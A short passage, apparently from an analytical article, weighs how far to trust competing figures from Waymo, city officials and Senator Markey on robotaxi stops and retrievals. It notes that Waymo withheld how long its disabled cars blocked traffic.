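The people who supply the evidence also often have a stake in how events are portrayed. Waymo at first treated its count of stops as confidential and later declined to tell the city how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. City officials had an interest in stressing the disruption, and Markey favours stricter regulation. Their figures can still be accurate. The city's 63 retrievals, for instance, fit Waymo's statement that fewer than 4 per cent of 1,593 stops needed one. Where the two sides agree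 despite opposite interests, the figure is probably sound, but only Waymo knows the length of the queue, which matters most for staffing.
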